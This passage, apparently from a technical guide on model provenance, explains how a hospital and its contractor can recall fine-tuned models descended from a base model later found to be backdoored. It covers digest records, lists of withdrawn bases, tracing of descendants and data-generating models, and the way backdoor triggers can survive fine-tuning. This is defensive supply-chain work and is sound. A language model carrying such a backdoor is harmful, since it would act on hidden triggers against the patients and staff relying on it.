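| The tokenizer and template are the intended ones | Digests of the files | The publisher and the contractor | Whether their contents are harmless |
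| The server runs this file | Digest check whenever the model loads | The hospital's IT staff | Whether someone has compromised the server |
| The model sorts patients well | Results on notes kept out of training | The hospital | Inputs nobody tested, including unknown triggers |

If another party had quantised or hosted the model, that party or a chip maker would replace the hospital in the relevant rows. The second row would stay the same no matter how much the contractor proved.

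### Recalling the descendants of a bad base

If researchers later find a backdoor in the base, the contractor's proof is still valid, but nobody should accept h₀ as a starting point any more. The hospital's software therefore needs to check a signed list of withdrawn bases when the model arrives and regularly afterwards.

Whoever manages the recall can trace the affected models through their records:

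1. Publish the bad file's SHA-256 digest and every known commitment to the same weights. A proof may contain only h₀, so a search for the file digest alone would miss it.
2. Find every model whose record lists one of these values as a parent.
3. Search for the children of those models in the same way, and repeat until no new ones turn up. Merged models count as affected if either parent is.
4. Warn the users, and send them the trigger if researchers know it.

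Digests also limit the recall to models built on the bad file. If an intruder replaced the publisher's file for two weeks, only models with the altered file's digest in their records are affected. Contractors who recorded only the base's name would have to find their original download or treat the model as suspect.

Such a search needs accessible records. Akgül and colleagues propose that a notary store h₀ before training begins, which would provide an index of descendants. They also say that removing data from a model later requires a way to update or revoke old proofs, but they don't design one. When models have no records, lineage tests can suggest which to examine, but these tests can't distinguish a clean copy of the base from a backdoored one.

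A secret base is harder to recall because hiding commitments contain fresh random numbers. Two contractors who use the same base will publish different values, and neither will match the recalled one. The contractor could prove that its hidden weights differ from the recalled file, but a copy with one changed weight would pass that test and still have the backdoor. The hospital would do better to require the contractor to tell an auditor confidentially which base it used.

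The search should also cover models that helped write the training data. In the children's hospital study by Aljohani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the summaries later used as training text. If someone trained a different base on such summaries, a search through parent models alone would miss the link to Qwen2.5-7B. The record therefore needs the digest of any model that helped write the dataset.

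A model fine-tuned from a backdoored base may not have a working backdoor, since fine-tuning sometimes weakens one. The hospital can test its model with the known trigger, but even if that trigger fails, a slightly different one may still work. It is safer to take the model out of service and repeat the fine-tuning from a clean base, using the records and settings identified in the original proof. In the meantime, attaching the old adapter to the clean base might work if the two base files are nearly identical, but the old proof doesn't cover that combination, so the hospital would have to test it as a new model.
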